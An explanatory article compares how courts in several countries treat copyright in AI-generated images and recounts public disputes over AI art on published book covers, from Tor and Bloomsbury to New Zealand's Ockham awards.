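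Over several rounds on the third logo, a handshake combined with a bell, the claimant picked one of four images, changed the skin colour of the hands, had the software fix a mistake with the fingers and asked it to "make the bell look more artistic". The court treated these changes as corrections or open-ended requests, and held that choosing among four suggestions was not enough on its own. It also gave no weight to the time he had spent or to his paid subscription.

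The German court seems right about these logos, but the claimant's prompts were vague, and the ruling came from a low-ranking local court. In *A German court rules that AI-generated designs do not benefit from copyright*, the law firm Potter Clarkson calls the judgment a logical application of EU case law but cautions that other EU courts may not follow it.

A Wolters Kluwer legal blog post, *The 'Prompter' as Copyright Author?*, offers Gerhard Richter's window in Cologne Cathedral as an example of work that might qualify for copyright. Richter chose 72 colours and set rules for mirroring the pattern, and a computer then arranged the 11,263 glass squares. Where chance produced something that looked like a number or a face, he changed it. In 2025 a Cologne appeals court repeated a finding that the window was "undisputedly" a protectable work. That word suggests that nobody in the case had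 argued otherwise, which weakens the finding as support. The window still shows how a person can leave the details to chance and keep control of the design. An illustrator who fixes the palette, the layout and the figures before generating anything is closer to Richter than to the Munich claimant.

### China: copyright for those who keep records

Chinese law has no special provision for AI images either, but Chinese courts have been more willing to accept prompts as creative work. In *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023, the claimant had generated an image with Stable Diffusion and posted it online, and the defendant had then shared it. The Beijing Internet Court held that the claimant owned the copyright because his prompts and settings had determined details of the picture. The award was only 500 yuan, but a commentator quoted in The Decoder's *Beijing Internet Court grants copyright to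 AI-generated image* pointed to the "trillion-dollar AI industry" behind the ruling.

The court also argued on policy grounds that copyright would encourage people to create with AI and so lead to more creative works, according to an account on the Chinese legal site ciplawyer.cn (2023). The British government, however, concluded that people hardly need encouragement to produce something so cheap. The British argument is more convincing for a picture that takes one prompt than for one that takes weeks.

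A second court, in Changshu, protected an AI image in a judgment reported in March 2025. The claimant had refined an image of half a heart through several rounds of changes to the prompts and settings, then edited it with ordinary software. *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) stresses the claimant's artistic choices.

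Chinese courts later ruled against other claimants. A court in Zhangjiagang rejected a claim over AI images of butterfly-shaped chairs, and Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright* described the ruling as excluding images that people make only by entering prompts. In September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court, which had decided *Li v. Liu*, announced that it had ruled against the creator of an image of a cat pendant and that an appeal had failed. The creator had made the image while working with the defendant, a Beijing technology company.

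In the cat pendant ruling, the court repeated that AI images can have copyright. As China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* explains, it also said that claimants must describe their creative thinking, give the content of their prompts, explain how they selected and changed the results, and support all of this with evidence. This claimant had no adequate records. The Zhangjiagang ruling is harder to reconcile with *Li v. Liu*, because the claimants in both cases had worked through prompts and settings. *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets all the cases as protecting only human creativity. That is a fair summary of the judges' aim, but a publisher can't use it to predict which court will hear a dispute.

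The same facts can therefore help a claimant in one country and hurt one in another. The US government treats Allen's 624 attempts as a sign that he did not control the result, while the Munich court considered effort irrelevant. In Beijing, a log of 624 prompts, each responding to the last image, would probably be the best evidence he could bring. But he would have to hand over the log, and he refused to show the US Copyright Office his prompts.

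### A book cover and 20,000 prompts in Japan

Of these disputes, only the Japanese one began with a book cover. In November 2025 police in Chiba, near Tokyo, referred a 27-year-old man to prosecutors for allegedly using someone else's AI-generated image on a book without permission, according to *First Copyright Violation Case Involving AI-Generated Images in Japan* (OECD, 2025). Another man had generated the image with Stable Diffusion in August 2024, and he told police he had used more than 20,000 prompts.

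Japan's Copyright Act defines a work as a creative expression of thoughts or sentiments. The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which oversees copyright, has issued guidance on how this applies to AI. According to Automaton's summary of the guidance, *Japan's legal experts think AI-generated images can qualify as copyrighted works*, whether an image qualifies depends on an overall assessment that includes the amount and content of the prompts and the number of attempts. Police decided that one AI-generated image qualified, citing the detailed instructions and the number of prompts, according to the legal guide *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Chambers, 2026).

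The figure of 20,000 prompts comes from the man who says he owns the picture. At Allen's pace of about eleven minutes a prompt, that many would take more than 3,600 hours, so the claimant must have worked very differently, perhaps by generating images in large batches or by counting images instead of prompts. The content of the prompts should matter more than their number, because someone can run one vague prompt thousands of times.

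A referral is also not a conviction. It passes the case to prosecutors, who decide whether to bring a charge, and their decision does not appear to be public. No Japanese court is known to have ruled that the image had copyright. Still, the police took the claim seriously enough to investigate a man for copying a picture that would probably have been free to use in the United States.

### One cover under six tests

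Suppose a self-publishing author asks Midjourney for a picture of a lighthouse keeper on a flooded staircase. She rewrites the prompt forty times, adding details about the pose, the lantern and the colour of the water, and saves every version. She picks one of the last four images and doesn't edit it. Another publisher then copies the picture onto the cover of its own novel in each of these countries. The answers below are estimates, and the American one follows the Copyright Office's position.

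| Country | What decides ownership | Does she own the picture? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Whether she or the software made the expressive choices | Probably not | The court has not yet ruled on Allen's picture |
| United Kingdom | Who made the arrangements for creating it, if it has no human author | Probably yes, for 50 years | How a work with no human author can be original, and when repeal might come |
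| Germany, under the EU test | Whether her creative choices dominate the picture | Probably not | Her prompts are more specific than those in Munich, and other EU courts may be more lenient |
| China | Whether she made creative choices and can prove it | Probably yes, thanks to her saved prompts | A court could follow the Zhangjiagang ruling |
| Japan | An overall assessment of her prompts and attempts | Unclear | Forty prompts are far fewer than 20,000, and no court has set a threshold |
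| India | Who caused the creation of the picture | Unclear | The toolmaker might have a better claim than she does |

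## What can publishers and illustrators protect when a cover involves AI?

A cover usually has a title, an author's name and a design as well as a picture, and people still make most of those parts. A US publisher can therefore own some of a cover even when nobody owns the picture, though often less than it might hope. An illustrator owns her pictures outright, but she can rarely use copyright to stop a publisher from replacing them with new ones in the same style.

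### Registering a cover with a generated wolf

Suppose a New York publisher brings out a fantasy novel. A staff designer prompts an image model and gets a wolf on a snowy ridge. A staff letterer draws the title by hand, with thorn branches growing out of the capitals, and the designer arranges the wolf, the title and the author's name. The publisher counts as the author of what its employees made. If the letterer were a freelancer, she would own the lettering until she signed it over in writing.

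The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) requires applicants to disclose AI-generated content and briefly explain what a person contributed. Applicants must use the Standard Application, so a self-publishing author can't use the cheaper form for a single work by one person. Reed Smith's *Supreme Court denies certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter* notes that these rules remained in effect after the Court turned down Stephen Thaler's appeal in March 2026. In July 2026 the Office sent Congress a fee schedule that would raise registration fees by 43%, possibly from mid-November, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from July 2026* (2026).

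For the wolf cover, the publisher could fill in the form like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Author | The publisher, as employer of the designer and the letterer |
| Author Created | Hand-drawn lettering; selection, coordination and arrangement of the lettering and of wolf artwork generated by artificial intelligence |
| Material Excluded | Wolf artwork generated by artificial intelligence |
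| Note to Copyright Office (optional) | Which tool the designer used, and for what |

The entry under "Material Excluded" is the disclaimer. The claim to selection and arrangement is modelled on the replacement registration for *Zarya of the Dawn*, which Knowing Machines' *Registration of "Zarya of the Dawn"* quotes. The publisher should not name the image model, or the company behind it, as an author. Applicants who can't work out what to write may state that the work contains AI-generated material, and the Office will contact them to settle the rest. If the designer's prompt was long and inventive enough, it might be copyrightable as writing, but that copyright would not cover the wolf.

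In the webinar *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023), the Copyright Office explained that applicants need to declare AI material if, roughly, it would be creative enough for copyright had a person made it. A patch of plain sky generated where the designer erased a lamp post would not need declaring. The generated wolf clearly would, and so, probably, would a generated pine forest behind a wolf that a person painted. The Office applies the same test to the AI features in Photoshop, so designers who use only that program still have to keep track of what it generated.

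### If the publisher claims the wolf anyway

The Copyright Office would probably register a cover with an undeclared AI-generated wolf at first. The Office receives about half a million applications a year, and an examiner looking at a finished cover usually has only the applicant's word for how it was made. The Office went back to Kristina Kashtanova about *Zarya* only after wide press coverage, according to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*. Other applicants have left AI off the form but revealed its use by naming an AI tool in the book's title or acknowledgments.

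A publisher that discovers the mistake can correct it by contacting the Office if the application is still pending, or by filing a supplementary registration if the cover is already registered. The supplementary registration adds the missing disclaimer to the public record. A publisher that leaves the error in place risks having the registration canceled, and the law firm Finnegan warns that other parties may challenge its validity.

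During a lawsuit, a court can disregard a copyright registration under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act if the applicant knowingly gave false information and the U.S. Copyright Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. The judge must ask the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, whether it would have refused. These requests are uncommon. The Office's *Copyright Office Filings Under Section 411* lists 44 replies from July 2009 to April 2026, more than half of them from before 2022.

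The penalty would be out of proportion to what the publisher gained by claiming the wolf. If the judge disregards the registration, the publisher loses its benefit for the lettering too and has to register again. It would probably also lose the chance to recover its legal fees and to receive statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss. Both generally require registration before the copying began or within three months of publication.

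In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), however, the Supreme Court held that a registration survives an error of fact or law that the applicant did not know about. A publisher that bought the wolf from a stock library, believing it was a painting, should therefore be safe in court, although the Office could still cancel the registration. The justices added that wilful blindness can count as knowledge, which may become important for publishers that have reason to suspect a picture is AI-generated and choose not to ask.

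### What the publisher could stop a rival from copying

If a rival copies the wolf from the cover onto its own novel, the publisher has a US copyright claim only if the rival also copies something the designer added, such as a broken chain painted around the wolf's neck. British or Chinese courts might well treat the wolf differently, for the reasons already given.

A designer can get somewhat more protection by building the picture out of many generated parts. In January 2025 the Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image that Kent Keirsey, head of the AI company Invoke, had made by regenerating one area after another. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the AI material. A rival could probably still legally copy a single figure from such a picture.

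Copyright doesn't cover ordinary letterforms. Federal regulations exclude "mere variations of typographic ornamentation, lettering or coloring", along with titles, names and short phrases. A rival could therefore copy a title set in a standard font, and probably also one drawn in plain, elegant capitals. The thorn branches are a drawing and should qualify for copyright. If the publisher wants to own part of this cover, it would gain most by paying for lettering that includes a picture.

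The publisher would have its best claim against a rival who copied the whole cover, including both the thorns and the layout. The layout alone is a weak basis for a lawsuit. The Office's manual for examiners says it generally won't register a compilation of only two or three elements, and this cover has three: a wolf, a title and an author's name. Even if a court accepted the arrangement as creative, a rival could avoid infringing by redrawing the title and moving it to the bottom. Anyone who reproduces the cover exactly is probably selling a pirated edition, and the publisher can then sue over the text of the novel.

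Takedown notices have similar limits. The publisher can ask an online shop to remove a tote bag that shows the complete cover. But if it knowingly makes a false claim in a notice to own the wolf by itself, it could have to pay the seller's losses.

### Trademark law and stock licences

Trademark law requires no human author, so it might protect some of what copyright doesn't. It protects signs that identify a product's source, which can include the product's overall look, known as trade dress. In the best precedent for publishers, Simon & Schuster launched its Silhouette Romance series in covers that looked much like those of Harlequin Presents. A judge ordered it to stop using the format, and the Second Circuit upheld the order in 1981.

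Harlequin had sold a long series in one consistent format, and readers had learned to recognise it. The publisher of a single wolf novel has no such history, so readers wouldn't associate the wolf with that company. If the same wolf appeared on twelve books over ten years, the publisher could plausibly claim it as a trademark. It could then stop a rival from using the wolf in a way that confused buyers, but someone who put the wolf on a wildlife calendar probably wouldn't infringe. The Supreme Court has also been wary of letting companies use trademark law as a substitute for copyright. In *Dastar* (2003), it rejected such a claim over a television series whose copyright had lapsed.

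If the wolf came from a stock library, the publisher's licence is a contract with the library, so it doesn't bind a rival that copied the wolf from the printed book. The rival could also license the same wolf. Adobe's terms forbid buyers to use a library picture in a trademark, which rules out the twelve-book plan. A publisher that wants exclusive rights to a wolf has to pay someone to draw one.

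### Santora v. Hachette Book Group

Robert Santora, a freelance artist, created covers for ten books by the thriller and romance novelist Sandra Brown. He sued Hachette Book Group after it gave Brown's books new covers. *Artist Accuses Hachette Of AI-Created Copyright Violations* (Weld, 20 June 2025) reported that Santora accused the publisher of using AI to make derivative covers from his artwork. He did not accuse Brown of anything.

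The accusation about AI was weaker than the headlines suggested. Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* found only one mention of AI in the original complaint, where Santora alleged "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their client suspects but can't yet prove, that Hachette had made the covers "by techniques such as artificial intelligence". Hachette, which restricts its authors' and artists' use of AI, replied that its in-house designers had made the covers. Plagiarism Today believed Hachette, mainly because a publisher with its own designers and a public stance against AI had little reason to use it. That is an argument from motive, and the case produced no public evidence either way.

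Santora mostly described the copying as a matter of the covers' general look. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *Romancing the AI*, he pointed to Brown's name in large sans-serif letters and to a cleaner, more unified appearance than her earlier covers had. The law firm expected him to struggle because a big font and a sleek, modern look are not protected. It thought a particular combination of layout, composition, colours and font placement could be protected if it reflected creative choices. In its view, Santora would have to show that Hachette had copied such a combination.

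In July 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed the claims because Santora had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the new covers, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. The "for now" suggests that he may be able to file a better complaint, and Plagiarism Today says he could appeal. He would need to identify specific elements of his paintings that reappear in Hachette's covers. Better evidence that Hachette used AI would not establish that similarity.

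### Why the use of AI made no difference

A copyright owner suing in New York has to prove both actual copying and substantial similarity. Proving actual copying usually means showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are alike in ways that suggest copying. Substantial similarity means that the defendant took enough of the work's protected expression. If Hachette had fed Santora's paintings into an image model, that would be excellent evidence of actual copying, but it would not show whether the finished covers contain his protected expression.

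Loeb & Loeb's *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026) describes how far this separation can go. Lynne Freeman claimed that Tracy Wolff's *Crave* series copied her unpublished novel, which was also about supernatural romance. The same literary agent had represented both women, received at least 10 to 15 of Freeman's drafts and notes, and sent a version of the manuscript to an editor at Wolff's publisher. The federal court for the Southern District of New York (2026) assumed, for the sake of argument, that Wolff's side had access to Freeman's work and that the similarities suggested copying, but it still ruled against Freeman.

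The court used the "more discerning" ordinary observer test, which New York judges apply when a work mixes protected and unprotected material. An ordinary observer would ask whether the two works feel alike. Under the more discerning test, the judge first tries to set aside the unprotected material, such as the tropes of paranormal romance, and then compares what remains, including any original way of combining the parts. New York judges can do this at the start of a case by looking at the two works side by side, so a publisher can win before it has to hand over any design files.

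For cover art, the comparison can leave very little to protect. Stormy light, an embracing couple, a lone figure running from the viewer and huge type for a famous author are all conventions that help readers recognise a romance or a thriller. If the first artist to use one of them owned it, every later publisher in the genre would need that artist's permission for decades. That rule would also hurt illustrators, who learn by borrowing from one another, and the richest publishers would end up owning the most valuable styles.

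Illustrators can fairly answer that this balance assumed imitation was slow and expensive. A publisher that wanted a cover in a painter's style used to have to hire someone who could paint that way, and the original painter was often the easiest choice. An image model removes most of that cost. This is a serious argument for changing the law, but under existing law judges have long ruled for defendants who imitated a style, and they are unlikely to create an exception for machines on their own.

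The artist Maya Hayuk lost a copyright claim against Starbucks in a case that did not involve AI. According to Steptoe's *Judge Swain Rejects Artist's Copyright Claim Against Starbucks Over Ad Campaign*, Starbucks asked her to make material for a campaign, she declined, and the campaign then appeared with art that she said took the "core" of hers. Hayuk admitted that the pictures were not "carbon copies". The judge dismissed her claim because the core of a body of work is close to a style, which copyright does not protect.

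### When imitation goes too far

An illustrator has a better chance of protecting her work when she can point to one picture and list what she invented in it. The photographer Jonathan Mannion photographed the basketball player Kevin Garnett from below, dressed in white and wearing heavy jewellery, against a cloudy sky. An advertising agency used the photograph, with permission, in a mock-up for Coors Light, then had another photographer make a similar picture for a billboard. The Southern District of New York (2005) found that the defendants had "almost certainly imitated" Mannion, but it still had to consider whether what they had copied was protected. It let the main claim go ahead, partly because Mannion had arranged the scene himself.

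A designer who gives an image model an existing cover and asks for something similar is doing much the same thing as the agency. If the result keeps the pose, angle, clothing and background that the first artist devised, the publisher may be liable, whether a person or a model drew the new version. Uploading the original also copies it, which could be a separate infringement. An illustrator would find the upload hard to discover without access to the publisher's files, and the publisher might defend it as fair use.

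Publishers can also infringe copyright by accident, because US law doesn't require intent. If the wolf were a near copy of a painting in the model's training data, the publisher would be liable to the painter and would own no copyright in the wolf. A court may accept the training as evidence of access. In the authors' case against OpenAI, also in New York, the judge refused to dismiss the claim over ChatGPT's output, according to Saul Ewing's *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY*. The judge found that the authors had adequately alleged actual copying, because they claimed that OpenAI had access to their books and that the output drew on them.

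### The artists' suit over training data

*Andersen v. Stability AI* could give illustrators a way around the similarity problem. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued the developers of image models in San Francisco in January 2023, and the defendants are now Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway AI. At first the suit had the same problem as Santora's. Finnegan explains that Judge William Orrick ruled in 2023 that the artists could not claim the models' output infringed without showing that it was substantially similar to the training images.

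The artists then focus more on the models themselves, arguing that a model is an infringing copy because it contains their works in a transformed state, and that a company distributes those works when it distributes the model. In August 2024 Orrick found both theories plausible enough to proceed. The NYU Journal of Intellectual Property & Entertainment Law notes that they depend on whether the systems contain the works in some form, a question Orrick left for a later stage. Researchers have extracted near copies of training images from such models, which helps the artists, but most illustrators' covers probably did not appear in the training data often enough to be extracted this way.

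If the artists win on this point, they won't have to show that any particular cover resembles their work. But their claim would be against the developers, so a publisher that used a generated wolf would not automatically owe anything to the illustrators whose paintings were used to train the model.

Orrick moved the hearing on whether to decide the case without a trial from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027 after Andersen asked for more time, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026). The law on similarity may have changed by then. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind Orrick, agreed to rehear an infringement case, and the Copyright Alliance expects the court to rewrite its long-standing test for substantial similarity, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from June 2026* (2026).

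## What happened when readers found AI images on published covers?

Copyright gives illustrators few ways to stop an AI-made cover, but anyone can complain about one in public. Since late 2022, readers, artists and booksellers have exposed AI images on the covers of several commercially published books. Publishers usually kept the covers. Much of the anger fell on the authors, many of whom hadn't known where the images came from.

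Six cases are documented well enough to compare. In four, the image came from a stock library. In the fifth, a freelance artist hid his use of AI from the author who hired him, and in the sixth, a design studio advertised its use of AI on its website.

### Stock images on publishers' covers

Tor unveiled its cover for Christopher Paolini's *Fractal Noise* in November 2022 and soon faced criticism. The cover included a stock image from Shutterstock whose maker had used Midjourney, according to Publishers Weekly. In a statement on 15 December, Tor said it had not known that the image might be AI-generated. Its in-house designer had worked the image into the cover, and Paolini had approved the result. Tor kept the cover "due to production constraints".

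Locus reported that Paolini defended the decision on Twitter, writing that if Tor moved the release date, the novel probably wouldn't come out in 2023 at all. That is believable, given how tightly publishers schedule releases, but it assumes that a new cover would have delayed the book. The designer had built the cover around a licensed image and could perhaps have replaced it faster than a painter could have made a cover from scratch. Tor did not say whether it had considered replacing the image.

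Some people protested by review-bombing the novel on the book-rating site Goodreads, leaving hostile ratings because of the dispute rather than the writing. Tor had chosen the image, but the ratings were attached to Paolini's book.

John Scalzi, another Tor novelist, announced that he would expect his own covers to use only human-made art, including the stock elements. He also stopped posting the AI images he had been making for fun. Scalzi accepted that Tor might not have known, or might not have paid attention, but thought this made things worse. His concern was reasonable, because a publisher can't keep a promise to use only human-made art if it doesn't know what it licenses.

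Bloomsbury had the same problem in May 2023, when readers noticed that the back of the UK paperback of Sarah J. Maas's fantasy novel *House of Earth and Blood* credited Adobe Stock for the wolf on the front. The Verge's *A bestselling fantasy novel is using AI-generated cover art* (2023) reported that the wolf matched a picture by Adobe Stock user Aperture Vintage that Adobe's site marked as AI-generated. Bloomsbury did not offer to replace the wolf. It replied that its in-house team had designed the cover and had been "unaware" that the image was AI when it licensed it, according to Locus' *Bloomsbury AI Controversy* (2023).

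It is unclear how much Bloomsbury's claim of ignorance excuses it. The label was on the listing when readers looked in May, but Adobe or the uploader could have added it after Bloomsbury bought the licence. Adobe's rules did require uploaders to label AI images, and Bloomsbury didn't argue that the label had been missing, so the designer may never have checked.

Many of the complaints were about money. Maas had sold more than 12 million books, and a freelance artist quoted by The Verge wrote that Bloomsbury "CAN afford to hire real illustrators". Creative Bloq's *This AI-generated book cover is causing controversy* (2023) collected similar posts and noted that some people suspected the image was used to save money. That explanation is not very convincing, though natural to suspect, because an illustrator's fee would have been tiny compared with the revenue from one of Maas's novels. Designers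 also use stock images because they are quick and already finished, which seems at least as likely a reason here.

Critics blamed Maas as well as Bloomsbury. She had praised the cover's design on Instagram, but had not commented publicly on where the wolf came from when The Verge published its report. It isn't clear what part she played in choosing the wolf.

The author fared worst in the third case. CamCat Books, a Colorado publisher, was preparing to release *The Stricken* by Morgan Shamy. The cover showed a woman with closed eyes behind a city skyline. On 1 July 2023 another novelist, Rebecca F. Kenney, accused CamCat on Twitter of knowingly using AI art. She had found the image of the woman on Adobe Stock, where the listing described it as "generated with AI".

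Kenney then posted screenshots, which The Daily Beast could not verify, of her private exchange with CamCat. In them, CamCat denied that AI had made the cover's main component and said that one of the cover's artists, TJ Barnwell, used AI much as writers use spell check and Grammarly. Kenney answered that those tools correct work a writer has already done. Her objection holds at least for this cover, because the woman takes up most of the picture and anyone with an Adobe account could buy the same figure.

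Shamy said she had had "NO idea" about the AI and was working with CamCat to change the cover. By late July, Kenney had complained that Shamy had blocked her, Shamy had accused Kenney of dragging her name through the mud, and strangers had sent Shamy hate messages. At the beginning of August, the book was still available to pre-order with the same cover, though CamCat, unlike Bloomsbury, had a month's warning before publication. The Daily Beast did not report what happened to the cover after that.

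Tor's second case involved *Gothikana*, which the romance author RuNyx had self-published in 2021. Tor's romance imprint Bramble reissued it on 23 January 2024 as a hardcover with coloured page edges, a foil stamp and detailed endpapers. On 9 February a book reviewer who posts on TikTok as @emmaskies identified two Adobe Stock images in the cover design. Adobe's site labelled both as AI-generated, and both had "Generative AI" in their titles. Her first video, which only raised the suspicion, drew more than 300,000 views, and the one that confirmed it drew more than 64,000. She warned viewers that publishers who accepted AI covers would go on to replace editors.

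Bramble did not respond to Publishers Weekly by press time, so it isn't known whether anyone at the imprint had noticed. Ignorance would be harder to accept this time, because Tor had been through the *Fractal Noise* dispute only fourteen months earlier and the words "Generative AI" in an image's title are difficult to overlook, unless the uploader added them later. Appearance was also a large part of what Bramble was selling, since the reissue was an ornate edition of a novel that readers could already buy.

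### A contest winner with sketches to prove it

Anyone could look up the stock images in a public catalogue. The next case was harder, because the artist supplied sketches and a layered file to back up his denial.

The fantasy author Mark Lawrence runs the Self-Published Fantasy Blog-Off, a yearly competition for novels, and used to hold a contest for their covers. The entry form asked whether AI had made any part of the cover, and Lawrence excluded every cover whose author didn't answer "no". The cover of M.V. Prindle's *Bob the Wizard* won in May 2023. Prindle had answered "no", but artists on Twitter said the picture was AI-generated. The man who had made it for Prindle denied this.

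*AI or not AI?* (Lawrence, 2023) recounts that Lawrence privately gave the artist several chances to admit to using AI, and the artist refused each time. The artist then sent sketches, photographs, an explanation of how he had combined them, and a Photoshop file with many layers. Lawrence showed these to the judges and to a Facebook group of 2,500 members. Most who replied were convinced, and nobody claimed to be sure the picture was AI-generated. At about one in the morning, Lawrence posted the material on Twitter, where people still doubted it. An hour later the artist withdrew the cover, and by the time Lawrence woke up he had seen enough to disqualify it as well.

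The artist's Photoshop file revealed that he had used AI. Readers used one of its layers to search Midjourney's archives and found pictures that matched parts of the cover, according to Sato's *How AI art killed an indie book cover contest* in The Verge. They also found the username of the account that had generated the pictures in a file name. Another artist, Rue Sparks, posted a 24-part analysis arguing that the files could not have come from the process he described, according to File 770's *SPFBO cover contest killed after discovery that 2023 winner was produced by AI* (2023).

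The search settled the matter because Midjourney happened to keep archives that outsiders could search. If the artist had run a model on his own computer, readers would have had no such archive, and the dispute might have ended with only expert opinion to weigh against the artist's word.

Prindle said the artist had misled him, and he hired someone else to make a new cover. Two other fantasy authors, Michael R. Fletcher and Clayton W. Snyder, had commissioned the same artist in April, partly because they admired the *Bob the Wizard* cover. They had told him not to use AI. They showed his work to artists who knew the image generators, concluded that it too contained AI elements, and raised more than $2,000 from supporters to pay for replacement art. Lawrence ended the cover contest for good. The organisers of a similar science fiction competition hinted that they might have to end theirs too.

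The fraud also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Someone on Twitter asked whether ChatGPT had written Prindle's novel, and someone else tried to retaliate against a blogger on the judging panel who had criticised the artist. Fletcher expected that artists without a published cover would now face "vicious scrutiny" and struggle to get their first commissions.

### The Ockham awards

None of these publishers faced a formal penalty. In November 2025, however, two books lost their place in New Zealand's leading literary awards for several weeks because of their covers.

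The Ockham New Zealand Book Awards go to books released during a calendar year, and the fiction winner receives NZ$65,000 (about US$37,000). The New Zealand Book Awards Trust opened entries for the 2026 awards on 7 August 2025. For the first time, its conditions of entry excluded books with AI-generated illustrations or AI-written content. According to RNZ's *Top writers ruled out of NZ book awards due to AI covers*, the conditions also stated that judges would consider each book as a whole, including the jacket. Entrants could still use AI for research, minor editing and formatting, and all had to declare that they understood the criteria.

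Quentin Wilson Publishing, a small company in Christchurch, entered two books. *Obligate Carnivore*, a story collection by Stephanie Johnson, had a cat with human teeth on its cover. *Angel Train*, four novellas by the former poet laureate Elizabeth Smither, had a steam train with an angel half hidden in its smoke. The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, reported that Wilson entered them in September, while a Guardian report reprinted in the Taipei Times (2025) gave the month as October. A bookseller who suspected that AI had made the covers told the trust, Wilson confirmed it, and the trust disqualified both books. *These Books Were Judged by Their A.I. Covers, and Disqualified* (Currier, 2025) quotes a New York Times report that the two authors learned of the AI art only through the disqualification.

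Wilson argued that this was unfair because the rule came too late. He said that by August designers had long since finished the covers of the books the awards would consider, so no publisher could have put the rule in a design brief. He added that the trust normally announces major changes a year ahead. Neither he nor the designers gave exact dates for the two covers.

The trust replied that publishers who printed locally had had "ample time" to read the conditions before entering, The Spinoff reported in *How two AI book covers forced the publishing industry to reckon with its future* (2025). Several other publishers had written to ask about covers that involved AI. Wilson told The Spinoff that he hadn't asked because he believed the books met the criteria. Nicola Legat, who chairs the trust, said it had consulted the local book trade before adopting the rule and had to apply it to every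 entrant, however distinguished.

Wilson and the trust were partly answering different questions. If Wilson had read the conditions in August, he would have known not to enter the books, or at least to ask first, but it would have been too late to change the covers. The awards covered books released from 1 January 2025, so a publisher could have had a book in the shops for seven months before learning that its cover broke the rule. The trust's own announcement partly supports Wilson. In *Submissions open for 2026 Ockham New Zealand Book Awards* (2025), the New Zealand Book Awards Trust told publishers that some criteria "signalled last year" had since changed and that it had added restrictions on AI. The rule therefore applied to covers that already existed, but Wilson should still have checked.

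The designers, Sugarcube Studios, didn't accept that they had done anything improper. In statements that Wilson passed on, the studio described AI as "a natural extension of our craft" and said it hoped that awards would come to recognise "human-directed digital design". Smither said that the designers had spent hours on her cover, whose angel was inspired by the painter Marc Chagall, and that the decision disrespected careful work.

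Wilson said he was happy for designers to use AI once they had come up with original concepts, and he believed they had worked that way here. But on a web page about its AI-assisted covers for his company, the studio wrote that the designer had used AI tools "to generate a range of concepts" suited to each book. That page showed covers for three other authors, so Smither's and Johnson's may have been made differently. Some of the concept for *Obligate Carnivore* was Johnson's, since she had suggested a "wicked-looking cat with fake teeth". The trust's rule excluded AI-generated illustrations, and an original idea behind one would not obviously have exempted it.

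Wilson had assumed that the studio would use AI but did not tell the authors. Johnson, who had no contact with the designer, thought the cat on her cover was a photograph of a real one with teeth added. She said she would have asked the studio not to use AI if she had known. The trust could not detect AI use either, and relied on publishers to ask their authors and designers. In this case the publisher did not ask, and a bookseller detected it.

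Johnson had written the stories in *Obligate Carnivore*, her 22nd book, over about twenty years. She worried that readers would assume AI had written it too, and that shops might refuse to stock it. The second fear had some basis. On 19 November the booksellers' trade association sent the trust its "unequivocal support" in *Letter of support for the NZ Book Awards Trust regarding AI use* (Rowland, 2025). The association argued that covers are signals to readers and that buyers have a right to know about AI-generated content, but it did not ask its members to drop the books. Smither said she cared little about the prize.

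### The trust changes its mind

On 5 December the New Zealand Book Awards Trust let both books back in. In *Book Awards Trust relaxes ruling on AI covers for 2026 awards* (2025), it stood by the rule but regretted the "collateral damage" to "two very fine authors". It also accepted that some publishers felt they had too little notice, but said they hadn't raised this when it announced the rule. The ban on AI-written text stayed in force for the 2026 awards.

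Wilson had by then told the trust that he had not fully engaged with the new rules and had not fully understood, when he entered the books, that their covers "were created with AI". This is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that he had assumed the studio was using AI. He may have distinguished between a designer using AI along the way and AI creating the cover. CamCat made much the same distinction in its messages to Kenney, but in both cases the people looking at the finished cover disagreed.

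Three other publishers had read the rules and told the trust's administrator that their covers originated with AI. The trust now invited them to resubmit their books. This was fair, because a reprieve for Wilson alone would have left the publishers who disclosed their AI covers worse off than the one who didn't. The three publishers' books had drawn no headlines, and the public might never have heard of them if a bookseller hadn't reported Wilson's.

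Neither Johnson's book nor Smither's was among the ten titles on the fiction longlist in January 2026 (Books+Publishing, *Ockham 2026 longlists announced*, 2026). There is no evidence that the covers counted against them. The judges could longlist at most 44 of more than 170 books across all categories, so most entries were bound to miss out. Johnson and Smither had both judged Ockham categories, and both said that covers had received very little consideration.

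The trust has since consulted the trade again. When it opened entries for the 2027 awards on 13 August 2026, it drew publishers' attention to an updated clause restricting AI (New Zealand Book Awards Trust, *Submissions open for 2027 Ockham New Zealand Book Awards*, 2026). Those awards cover books released from 1 January 2026, so some publishers may again have seen the exact wording only after their books came out, though most were probably expecting a rule after the events of 2025.

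### The six cases side by side

| Book | Source of the image | Who knew beforehand | How it came to light | What happened to the cover | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fractal Noise* (Tor, 2022) | Shutterstock | Tor says it did not | Criticism after Tor unveiled the cover | Tor kept it | Hostile ratings for Paolini's novel |
| *House of Earth and Blood* (Bloomsbury, 2023) | Adobe Stock | Bloomsbury says it did not; unclear for Maas | Readers followed the credit on the back cover | Bloomsbury announced no change | Criticism of Bloomsbury and Maas |
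| *The Stricken* (CamCat, 2023) | Adobe Stock | CamCat apparently knew its artist used AI; Shamy says she did not | A fellow novelist found the stock listing | Unchanged a month later | Hate messages to Shamy |
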